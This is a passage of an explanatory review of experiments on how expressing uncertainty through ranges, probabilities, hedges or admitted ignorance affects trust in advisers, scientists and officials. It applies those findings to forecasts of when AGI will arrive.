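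In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, seemed more drawn to the overconfident adviser. This doesn't strictly conflict with the previous finding, because enjoying thought is different from distrusting one's first answer. Together, though, the findings make it risky to predict how legislators or investors will react just from how clever they are.

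Professional experience may help people recognize false precision. The INSEAD article describes research by Loschelder and colleagues on price negotiations. Amateurs and professionals both responded well to precise opening offers up to a point, but beyond it professionals concluded that the other side was incompetent. AI researchers might react the same way to a colleague who named the month AGI would arrive.

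### Personal doubt and unknowable questions

People may punish signs of personal doubt more than stated uncertainty about the world, which would reconcile these experiments. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that people intuitively separate uncertainty about things someone could know from uncertainty due to chance, and that their wording shows which they have in mind. People usually say "I am 90% sure" when the uncertainty is in their own knowledge and "a 90% chance" when it is in the world.

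Gaertig and Simmons's earlier results mostly fit this pattern. Advisers were rated lower when they said "I am not sure", higher when they stated a chance, and about the same when they said "I am 57% confident". Saying "I'm not sure" may also lower trust in AI systems. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an AI system sometimes began its answers with that phrase. Users had less confidence in those answers and accepted fewer of them, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

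Studies of pronouns fit less well. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, asked 81 psychology students to judge a man's football predictions, which began with either "I am" or "It is". The students thought him more knowledgeable with "I am" if they believed he was an expert, and with "It is" if they believed he was a novice. Oba and Berger (2022) report six studies in which hedges that took a personal perspective were more persuasive than general ones because they made the speaker seem more confident. An expert who says "I am not sure" is therefore probably hurt by sounding unconfident rather than by using the first person, since "I am almost certain" also uses it and sounds confident.

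Reconciling these findings also requires considering what listeners think anyone could know. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to compare an adviser who said an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years with one who said $5,000 to $7,000. The more participants thought that chance determined the return, the more they favoured the range. The same held for builders' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

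A correlation might only mean that the kind of people who see outcomes as random also tend to prefer ranges, so Rude and colleagues also tried to change how knowable an outcome seemed. They asked 700 people to imagine hiring a stock trader and showed them a share's past performance. Some saw a chart of absolute changes and others a chart of relative changes. The researchers expected the first to make the price look knowable and the second to make it look random. The candidates' forecasts for the share varied in width, from exactly $575 to anywhere between $495 and $655. People who saw the relative changes preferred wider forecasts. Two further experiments found a similar shift in whom people would choose after they read articles that presented court settlements or weight loss as either knowable or a matter of chance.

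Another study used two games from the 2023 basketball finals, one already played and one due that night. For the finished game, people thought better of those who gave a narrow range for the total score. For the upcoming game, they preferred forecasts with ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, tested informants who admitted outright ignorance. Adults and children over nine preferred a confident informant when the information was knowable, but one who admitted ignorance when it wasn't. This is consistent with Backus and Little's model, in which admitting ignorance can do better than answering confidently if listeners know that the question has no available answer.

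The simple reconciliation is only partly right. Personal doubt seems to hurt an adviser most when listeners believe a better expert wouldn't have it. This could explain why "I am not sure" lowered ratings even for ball games. Nobody can predict a game for certain, but a good adviser can know the odds, and one who is "not sure" may sound as if they haven't looked them up. This doesn't explain the penalty for "probably", though, and no experiment here varied the adviser's doubt, the form of the forecast and how knowable the answer was together.

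### From a ball game to an AGI date

If the head of an AI laboratory told a legislator, "I'm not sure, but it will probably be around 2035," the answer would contain both of the phrases that lowered ratings in Gaertig and Simmons's earlier studies. "There's about a 75% chance by 2040" also expresses a good deal of uncertainty, but in a form that their participants liked. The laboratory head has a decent reason to prefer the second answer, because the effect of wording appeared repeatedly and with money at stake, though only a few dollars.

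These experiments are less helpful for choosing which probability to give. The same forecast might imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2060. Participants disliked odds near 50%, which suggests that the 90% figure would be better received. But a 50% chance is more useful for planning around a date than for picking the winner of a game, so the dislike may not extend to AGI forecasts.

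It is also unclear how wide a range listeners will tolerate. In the football studies, the top of the range was typically about twice the bottom, whereas a forecast of AGI between 2029 and 2060 runs from about two years away to more than thirty. Gaertig and Simmons claim only that reasonably sized ranges persuade, and Rude and colleagues found that people rated very wide ranges lower even when the game hadn't been played yet.

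The legislator's reaction would depend largely on whether they think the date is knowable. Someone who sees AGI as an engineering project may expect the person running it to know the schedule, and take a wide range as evasion. Someone who thinks AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet may find the same range sensible. The laboratory head could try to influence the legislator's view by explaining why the date is uncertain before giving the range, much as Rude and colleagues did with their articles. An outside academic might find that easier, because nobody suspects an academic of hiding an internal timetable.

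The pressure to sound certain also depends on the setting. A laboratory head who briefs one official in private resembles the lone adviser in Moore's game, where the trend towards more precise advice disappeared without competition. The same person has more reason to sound certain on a conference stage or in a news report that quotes five forecasters, because others are competing for the audience's attention.

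Listeners in most of these experiments had little reason to care which answer was true. A legislator with a bill to pass or an investor with shares to sell may want a particular answer. According to the INSEAD article, Gaertig and Simmons warned against extending their findings to every situation. The article gives the example of a manager who already favours a job candidate and would rather hear "definitely" than "probably". People may also need a single figure for practical reasons. The economist's blog post reports that council planners usually want one population number for each year, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected politicians. With AI forecasts, a planner like that could trust a range of dates more and still ask for a single date.

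The experiments provide the least evidence about declining to forecast. Gaertig and Simmons's unsure advisers still named a winner, and their uncertain advisers still gave odds or a range. Only Kominsky and colleagues tested informants who said they didn't know, and they used questions that participants could recognise as unanswerable. When a laboratory head refuses to give either a date or odds, a legislator may not see the question that way.

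## Experiments on public trust in scientists and officials who state uncertainty

In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experiments that compared messages with and without a statement of uncertainty. On average, stating uncertainty made no difference to how much people trusted the source, and 23 of the experiments found no significant effect.

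A small experiment can easily miss a small effect, so the average is better evidence than the count of 23. Many of the experiments also had faults that could have hidden an effect. *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (KFi, 2026) reports that 18 of them included some uncertainty in the message that was meant to have none, through words such as "about" or "maybe". Nine changed something else along with the uncertainty, such as how complicated the text was. But Dries and colleagues found no overall effect in the seven experiments without major faults either.

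It is harder to judge how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. All but one of the experiments used invented texts, 15 named no particular author, and almost all measured trust immediately after people read the text. Unlike an anonymous author, a famous AI researcher has a reputation, and any damage or benefit to it from repeatedly telling reporters "I don't know" may take years to build up.

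### Gaps, imprecision and disagreement

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) examines whether the effect of stating uncertainty depends on what scientists say they are uncertain about. It pools 43 articles, which report 71 studies with almost 63,000 participants.

| What the message admits | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes to the subject |
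|---|---|---|
| Known gaps in scientific knowledge | d = 0.09 | Not significant |
| Imprecise methods or measurements | Not significant | d = −0.15 |
| Disagreement among experts, or conflicting evidence | Not significant | d = −0.12 |

The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a *d* of 0.09 would be about an eighth of a point. If 50 in 100 readers of a plain message rated its source above some level, about 54 in 100 readers of a message that admitted gaps would do so. No individual speaker would notice such a gain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so it is barely clear that there is any gain.

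Guo and colleagues suggest that people blame gaps in knowledge on the world's complexity rather than on scientists, and give scientists some credit for being open about those gaps. The losses in the other column are also small, and the −0.15 figure comes from only three studies. None of the three kinds of uncertainty significantly changed what people intended to do. Uncertainty also did not significantly affect credibility in studies about technology, the subject closest to AI, although it slightly lowered credibility in studies about health.

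The category for imprecise measurements includes both numeric ranges and vague remarks that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower. In experiments that separated the two, people reacted to them quite differently.

### A range or a vague sentence

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global temperatures. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only that figure, and others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate, which "could be somewhat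 higher or lower".

People who read the vague sentence thought the figure was much less certain than people who saw the range did, although both described the same uncertainty. The range shows that the estimate is probably within 5% of the truth. The word "somewhat" doesn't specify the size of the error, and readers seem to have assumed a larger one.

The next table gives the averages across all four online experiments, compared with a plain figure. The numbers in brackets show how many readers in 100 would rate the figure or its source above the median rating from readers of the plain figure, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

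| What readers saw beside the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | d = −0.15 (44) | d = −0.03 (49) |
| A sentence saying only that the figure was uncertain | d = −0.55 (29) | d = −0.21 (42) |

The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the figure, but it reduced trust in the people who produced the figure much less. Most of the evidence for that smaller loss comes from the first experiment. In the other three, the vague sentence didn't significantly reduce trust in those people.

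People also paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". The changes didn't significantly affect how uncertain the figure seemed and had small, uneven effects on trust. Readers may not have known whether 71,000 people either way is a lot for an unemployment estimate. Dates are easier to judge, so an audience would probably notice the difference between a five-year range and a thirty-year one.

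In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. In proportion, that is roughly as wide as saying that AGI is between three and 35 years away. Trust in the figure didn't fall when the article gave the range with the central estimate, but it did when the article gave the range alone. Neither version lowered trust in the civil servants responsible. A forecaster who says "2035, with a range from 2029 to 2060" may therefore inspire more trust in the forecast than one who says only "between 2029 and 2060". The word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

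The field test ran in a real BBC article about the labour market on 15 October 2019. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the rate less certain, but trusted neither the rate nor the statisticians any less. This supports the finding that giving a range does not reduce trust. The test did not include the vague sentence, so it provides no evidence on whether vague wording reduces trust in real news.

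Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced both, but trust in the source fell by only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. That loss was detectable only when the researchers combined data from all the countries.

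The vague sentence, a verbal hedge, is the closest these experiments come to declining to forecast, but its readers still received a figure. If people dislike the sentence because it lacks bounds, declining should do at least as badly, but none of these experiments tested that. Kerr and colleagues do cite a study in which people had less trust in health communicators who said they were "not exactly sure" how well a flu vaccine would work. That result resembles the penalty for unsure advisers.

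### Predictions of deaths and sea levels

Most of these figures described the present, and people might be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future. Kerr and colleagues tested this in a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK in May 2020. Half read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 over the past week, and the other half read that about 591 a day would die in the coming week. In each half, participants saw the number alone, with a range, or with the vague sentence.

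People generally thought the forecast was less certain than the current figure, but they trusted it just as much. The vague sentence lowered trust in both numbers, but the range didn't. Trust in the source didn't change in any condition. The comparison is flawed because Kerr and colleagues used only real figures, and the forecast had a much wider range (371 to 1,081) than the current figure (439 to 698). If anything, though, the wider range should have made the forecast look worse.

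Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults about a forecast of sea level rise over the next hundred years. One group read that global warming would raise the oceans by about 4 feet. Another also read a worst case, and a third read both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet.

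Giving people the full range of a prediction instead of a single estimate raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*. Giving only the worst case brought no such gain. A speaker who does that may seem to be arguing for something, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

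Some participants also read that storm surges could worsen the effects of rising seas in ways nobody could predict, and this eliminated the gain in trust. According to Stanford's account, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower in this group than in the group who saw only the single estimate. In their abstract, Howe and colleagues claim only that the gain disappeared, so the further loss may be within the margin of error.

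Howe concludes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that too much uncertainty backfires. But the statement about storm surges also introduced a new danger and withdrew the assurance that 7 feet was the worst that could happen. AI forecasters often do something similar when they give a range of dates for AGI and then say that nobody can tell what it would do to society. The second remark may be more important, and this experiment suggests that by making it they could lose whatever trust the range had earned.

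Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which people shown a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists than those shown a single number.

### Honesty and competence

The averages near zero could also hide opposite effects on perceived honesty and competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites research by Johnson and Slovic as evidence that admitting uncertainty can raise a source's perceived integrity while lowering its perceived competence for some people. In one study, 66% of participants thought a source who discussed uncertainty in the numbers seemed more honest.

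Readers in the BBC test rated the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness separately. The range changed neither rating, which is evidence against a loss in one cancelling out a gain in the other. Readers who thought the statisticians competent also tended to think them trustworthy (the ratings had a correlation of 0.80). Janssen and Jucks (2023), in *The Impact of Communicating Advocacy and Scientific Uncertainty on a Scientist’s Trustworthiness*, found that a scientist who stated uncertainty was rated higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence.

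These findings don't rule out a trade-off for someone who refuses to give any figure. A statistician who publishes a range has visibly done some work, so readers have little reason to doubt their competence. Saying "I have no date to give you" provides no such evidence, so it seems most likely to make the speaker look honest but less competent.

### Who raises the doubt

Expressing uncertainty about research can raise or lower its credibility, depending on who expresses it. Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment in which Ratcliff and Wicke rewrote a *Newsweek* article about genetic markers for depression. The article presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain, and attributed that view either to the scientists who made it or to outsiders. Readers found the research most credible when its own scientists disclosed its limits, and least credible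 when outsiders did.

Earlier results were less consistent. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes a study in which Jensen found that readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the researchers themselves admitted uncertainty, but didn't rate their expertise differently. A later study by Jensen and colleagues found that people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the doubts. The two studies measured trust in different groups, which may explain the conflict. Outside criticism could weaken one team's claims while reassuring readers that doctors check each other's work.

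Hinton and Huang have made similar criticisms of Hinton's risk estimate. Ratcliff and Wicke's results suggest that the criticism would do less harm coming from Hinton himself, so forecasters have a reason to state the weaknesses of their estimates before their critics do.

Presenting uncertainty as disagreement among experts is riskier than presenting it as a range or probability. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement or conflict in science, and disagreement never had a positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none.

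Guo and colleagues later found that disagreement slightly worsened attitudes but didn't significantly reduce credibility. They used stricter criteria for including studies and averaged the effects, while Gustafson and Rice had looked for patterns across studies' findings. So disagreement probably does some harm, but less than Gustafson and Rice's review implied.

Disagreement between sources seems to damage their credibility more than shared uncertainty does. In one of the experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people read about the effectiveness of a medicine from sources who either contradicted each other or were ambiguous. The average credibility rating was about 49 for the ambiguous sources and 38 for the conflicting ones. Identifying the sources as doctors raised both ratings by about 13 points but left the gap almost unchanged. Similarly, the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues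 cites a study about aluminium and Alzheimer's disease in which experts who took opposite sides were seen as less credible than experts who all agreed the matter was uncertain.

Journalists covering debates about AI risk are also likely to find disagreement first, because confident opponents such as Yampolskiy and LeCun make a better story than a hundred researchers who give wide ranges for their estimates.

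### What the audience already believes

Prior beliefs can reverse the effect of stated uncertainty on trust. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. The participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they weren't. Half of the messages also said in words that the finding was uncertain and why. A second study used the same design with 1,001 people to test messages about whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900.

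When the message stated no uncertainty, people trusted sources that agreed with them and distrusted those that didn't. Stating uncertainty narrowed this gap by lowering trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raising it among people who doubted it. In the hurricane study, a one standard deviation increase in agreement raised trust in the source by 0.46 standard deviations when the message stated no uncertainty, but by only about 0.05 when it did.

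That pattern could produce an average effect of zero in an audience divided between believers and sceptics, even if hardly anyone was indifferent. An AI researcher who says that AGI may be five years away and explains why this is uncertain would gain trust from a legislator who thinks the idea is absurd, but might disappoint people who have already planned their careers around that timeline.

However, greater trust in a source didn't always make people more likely to believe its claims. When participants read that hurricanes had become more frequent, a statement of uncertainty made them less likely to believe it, whatever they had thought before. Sceptics therefore trusted the source more but found the claim less convincing.

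Studies disagree on whether prior beliefs affect how people react to uncertainty. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who favoured immigration trusted the official figures more, but both camps reacted to uncertainty in the same way. Dries and colleagues suspect that the message wasn't controversial enough. Another possible explanation is that people can feel strongly about immigration without knowing whether a net figure of 101,000 is too high. Research on climate projections fits the newer results better. In one study cited by Dries and colleagues, Republicans in particular viewed climate scientists more favourably when a projection came with a 90% interval.

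Readers' tolerance for uncertainty may also affect their trust. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) showed Americans journalism that presented brain imaging either as full of uncertainty or as close to making mind-reading possible. These articles are unusually similar to much writing about AI. Among readers with high science literacy, trust seemed to depend on whether the author's uncertainty matched their own tolerance for it. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

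### From official statistics to AI timelines

These experiments give a government official who must talk about AGI reasonable grounds for offering a central estimate with a range. In most of the tests, including one of a forecast a week ahead, ranges did little or no harm to trust in the source. Howe and colleagues found that a range increased trust when the forecast was for a century ahead. Saying "it could be sooner or later" instead is worse, mainly because it makes people believe the estimate less.

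An official statistician can calculate a range from the size of a survey, but a range for AGI's arrival, such as "2029 to 2060", mostly records someone's judgement. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 413 experiments and found that researchers had seldom studied this kind of *deep uncertainty*, in which experts don't know the probabilities or can't agree on a model for working them out. A legislator who learned that nobody had calculated the AGI range might trust it less than ranges in other fields.

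The experiments in *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that telling people the quality of the evidence was uncertain lowered their trust in the information, and their use of it, about as much as telling them the quality was low. A candid forecaster whose estimate of 2035 is a gut feeling would have to say so, and many listeners may then disregard the estimate.

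The speakers in these experiments also differ from AI developers. British statisticians began with ratings above 5 out of 7 for both competence and trustworthiness, and few people suspect them of having a financial interest in the unemployment rate. The head of an AI company has money at stake and starts with a more divided audience. Listeners might take a wide range in that person's forecast as unusual candour or as a way of avoiding accountability, and experiments with anonymous civil servants can't show which.

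Stating uncertainty may make an audience less likely to act on a warning, even if the speaker's reputation is unharmed. *Navigating doubt* (2026) found that uncertainty about a new medical treatment made people think it less effective and accept it less readily, while the kind of uncertainty made no difference to how credible they found the message. Legislators could likewise believe an official's range of forecasts for AGI and still not prepare for it.

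## Experiments on trust after a forecast changes or fails

Admitting uncertainty might gain a speaker no trust at first but still protect them if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Dries and colleagues found an average effect of zero in their meta-analysis, but that can't rule out this protection, because almost all of the experiments measured trust before anything could prove the source wrong. To test for it, researchers have to show people a statement, reveal that it was mistaken, and see whether people forgive a cautious speaker more readily than a confident one.

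### Official statements that turned out wrong

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a fictional announcement by a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In one version, the authority expressed no doubt. In another, it said the finding was uncertain but gave no reason. Two others attributed the uncertainty to either the small number of people vaccinated so far or gaps in patient tracking. Participants rated the authority's trustworthiness, read that new data did show a link, and then rated it again.

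The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm. This was a demanding test because the authority had been wrong about whether there was a danger. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries suggested that people who know the evidence may change are less likely to see a later change as incompetence or dishonesty. Dries called the setup "very artificial", and most of the participants were young and educated.

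Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran a similar test on 328 British adults in November 2020. Half imagined a government representative announcing that a vaccine was 60% effective. The other half imagined hearing that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Both groups then learned that the best available research put its effectiveness closer to 40%.

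Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative about equally (d = 0.01). Afterwards, the group that heard the cautious version trusted the representative more (d = 0.34). With a difference of that size, about 63% of people who heard the cautious version would trust the representative more than the typical person who heard the confident one.

Trust still fell sharply in both groups, although the test statistics imply that the cautious representative lost a little under two-thirds as much as the confident one. The range may not fully explain this difference. The confident representative also promised that the vaccine would bring infections down and allow restrictions to end, while the cautious one only hoped so, and some participants may have trusted the confident representative less because of the broken promise.

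The true figure of 40% lay outside the cautious representative's range, so that forecast failed too, and the range can't have protected the representative by being correct. Participants may have given credit for the open admission that the data were limited, or they may simply have seen 50% as a smaller miss than 60%.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested how people react when a result is worse than estimated but still just inside the stated range. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 UK residents a manufacturer's estimate of how safe or how effective a vaccine was, with or without a range. An update then put the figure near the worst end of that range. Among people who read about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine after the update and more likely to say it had performed as expected. The result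 for safety was in the same direction but wasn't quite significant. The estimated risk of serious side effects had risen from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and many people didn't seem to find that surprising even without a range.

The experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues is evidence about influence more than credibility, because they didn't measure trust in the manufacturer. Explaining why the estimate was uncertain added little, which suggests that a range can protect a speaker without a long explanation.

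Leaving out a vaccine's drawbacks may carry a similar risk to leaving out the uncertainty. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that stressing only the benefits can undermine confidence in health messages and in the people who deliver them, especially when what the public sees seems to contradict what it was told.

Attaching warnings to every claim would probably not protect a speaker from losing trust. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) found that people trusted a health authority less after reading a text that stressed uncertainty about vaccination, a subject on which scientists broadly agree. Stressing uncertainty about AI timelines carries less of this risk, because there is no such agreement about them.

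### Witnesses and advisers caught in a mistake

In an experiment reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), students judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to The Psychologist, the students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

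Both mistakes were about small matters, but listeners used them to judge how far to trust the witness's confidence about the accident itself. A researcher who wrongly insists that a particular AI system will be released by June could lose credibility on AGI in the same way, long before anyone can check the AGI forecast.

In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people treat a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well the two match. After that, they judge the witness by calibration, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom they believe.

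Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested this with money at stake in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013). Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of an invented adviser. Some advisers were on average 95% sure of their answers and others 30% sure. Each adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. In the first study, with 184 people, the researchers always revealed the correct weights. In the second, with 377, they revealed the adviser's accuracy to some participants, hid it from others, and let the rest pay to see it. The table gives the advisers' average credibility ratings, where higher means more credible.

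| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right (first study) | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always right (second study) | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong (first study) | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Always wrong (second study) | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing about accuracy (second study) | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Advisers gained credibility by sounding confident when nobody could check their claims, but lost it when their confidence proved baseless. Those who were unsure but right lost little credibility, and in the second study the gap between 4.41 and 4.27 was not statistically significant.

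Sah and colleagues also measured advisers' influence by how far participants moved their own guesses towards the advice. When participants could see the answers, they followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Caution therefore reduced the damage that errors did to an adviser's reputation, but it didn't keep people following bad advice. When participants couldn't see how accurate the advice was, they moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards that of unsure ones.

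Five errors in a row are also unusually strong evidence that an adviser was overconfident. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified each time would make five straight mistakes about three times in ten million, compared with about one time in six for an adviser whose 30% confidence was justified. But AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster who was 95% sure of a date and missed it could plausibly claim to have been unlucky.

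Studies in other fields mostly agree. In one cited by Batteux and colleagues, people who learned of a terrorist attack and then read the earlier forecasts judged forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In a study of investment, people had less trust in forecasters who had been wrong without acknowledging uncertainty, but they didn't withdraw their money. However, a study of geological forecasts found that expressing uncertainty made no difference to how much credibility forecasters lost after an unlikely event occurred.

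### Why some overconfident people keep their status

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that being exposed as overconfident can be harmless. In three studies, which Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, they either measured overconfidence in groups or had people display it on purpose. Confident people gained status at first. Even after their groups saw clear evidence of how well everyone had done, the overconfident people had no less status than those who had judged themselves accurately.

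Tenney and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the group members had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice. To test this, they asked 444 people to choose a partner for a paid task. Some read statements from two candidates, one who claimed to have done better than the vast majority on a practice round and one who expected to have scored below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates only talked about their backgrounds. The confident man sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward and spoke softly.

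Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The share choosing the confident candidate dropped from 68% to 40% among those who had read statements, but only from 69% to 67% among those who had watched the videos. A repeat with 201 people and a different task produced similar results.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by *plausible deniability*. People can check a written boast against a score, but a loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to an exact prediction. When a later experiment clearly tied the confident manner to a claim that could be proved false, that manner became a liability too.

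The accuracy of the forecasts is a simpler explanation for part of the written result. The cautious candidate correctly predicted a below-average score, while the confident candidate's prediction was wrong. Participants' average rating of the cautious candidate was 3.19 both before and after they saw the scores, while the confident candidate's fell from 4.39 to 2.80. The experiment therefore compared a right forecast with a wrong one as well as doubt with confidence. A researcher who says "I don't know when AGI will come" makes no prediction, so they can't later gain credibility from having predicted correctly.

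An uncomfortable implication of the finding about manner is that a conference speaker who sounds certain that AGI is near but never names a year may keep an audience's respect whatever happens, while a researcher who writes "by the end of 2028" runs a much bigger risk of losing it.

### How the chance of a check changes the choice

Suppose a legislator asks two forecasters whether a new AI system will pass a certain test by next summer. One is certain it will, and the other puts the chance at 60%. The true chance is 50%. The table shows how many points of reputation each would gain or lose. The points are invented, but their order roughly follows the pattern Sah and colleagues found.

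| Forecaster | Nobody checks | A check shows that it passed | A check shows that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 12 | −20 |
| Cautious | 4 | 8 | −2 |

If somebody checks, the confident forecaster can expect (12 − 20) / 2 = −4 points and the cautious one (8 − 2) / 2 = 3. Their overall averages depend on how likely a check is:

- With a 10% chance of a check, the confident forecaster averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6 points, and the cautious one 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9.
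- With a 90% chance, the confident forecaster averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6 points, and the cautious one 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1.

With these payoffs, a cautious forecaster scores higher on average than a confident one once the chance of a check exceeds about 46%. This advantage also depends on the forecaster being fairly likely to be wrong. If the system had an 80% chance of passing, the confident forecaster would still score slightly higher, 6.0 points to 5.8, even with a 90% chance of a check.

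The example assumes that the legislator is equally likely to check both forecasters, which probably favors the cautious one. In an experiment by Sah and colleagues, an adviser's confidence made participants less likely to buy the feedback that would have shown it was unjustified. Feedback on the adviser's accuracy cost a lottery ticket, and 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Across all photographs, participants bought feedback about 32% of the time with unsure advisers and about 13% of the time with confident ones.

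### Seeing, remembering and connecting

Early caution can protect a forecaster only if the audience sees the outcome, remembers what the forecaster first said, and connects the two. The researchers helped their participants do this. They revealed the outcome within minutes, and Tenney and colleagues even reprinted the candidates' statements beside the scores. Connecting confidence with accuracy also takes some mental effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) found that adults marked down people whose confidence didn't match their accuracy. Children aged five and six did not, although they did use confidence and accuracy separately.

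A legislator who hears a forecast of AGI in 2035 may have left office by then. One still in office may remember the year but forget the range around it, or may have read a headline that left it out. There will also be no clear outcome to compare with the forecast if people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

Revisions test trust sooner, because the forecaster tells the audience directly that a date has changed. The vaccine experiments are fairly close to this situation, since new evidence in them overturned an earlier statement. But they covered only one correction, and an AI forecaster may change a date every year. Audiences who never noticed the original uncertainty can also take a revision as proof of failure, as happened after Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project revised the dates behind its scenario *AI 2027*.

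Forecasters can remind listeners who may have forgotten the original range. A researcher who moves a forecast from 2035 to 2040, for example, could repeat the original range of 2029 to 2060 alongside the new date, so that listeners can see that the change falls well within it. No experiment here tested such a reminder, but it would give listeners the information that the researchers gave their participants.

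Declining to forecast protects credibility more completely, but it also gives up the chance to gain credibility by being right. In the second study by Sah and colleagues, unsure advisers whose answers proved correct scored 4.27, compared with 3.20 for unsure advisers whose accuracy was unknown. A researcher would have to give some forecast, such as a cautious range for AGI, to have any chance of that gain.

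## Surveys and experiments about AI forecasts and AI scientists

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from ball games, vaccines and official statistics. Far fewer researchers have tested messages about AI. Most of them studied whether a message changed people's minds rather than what people thought of the person who delivered it, so their work is better evidence about influence than about credibility.

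### Whether a nearer date alarms people more

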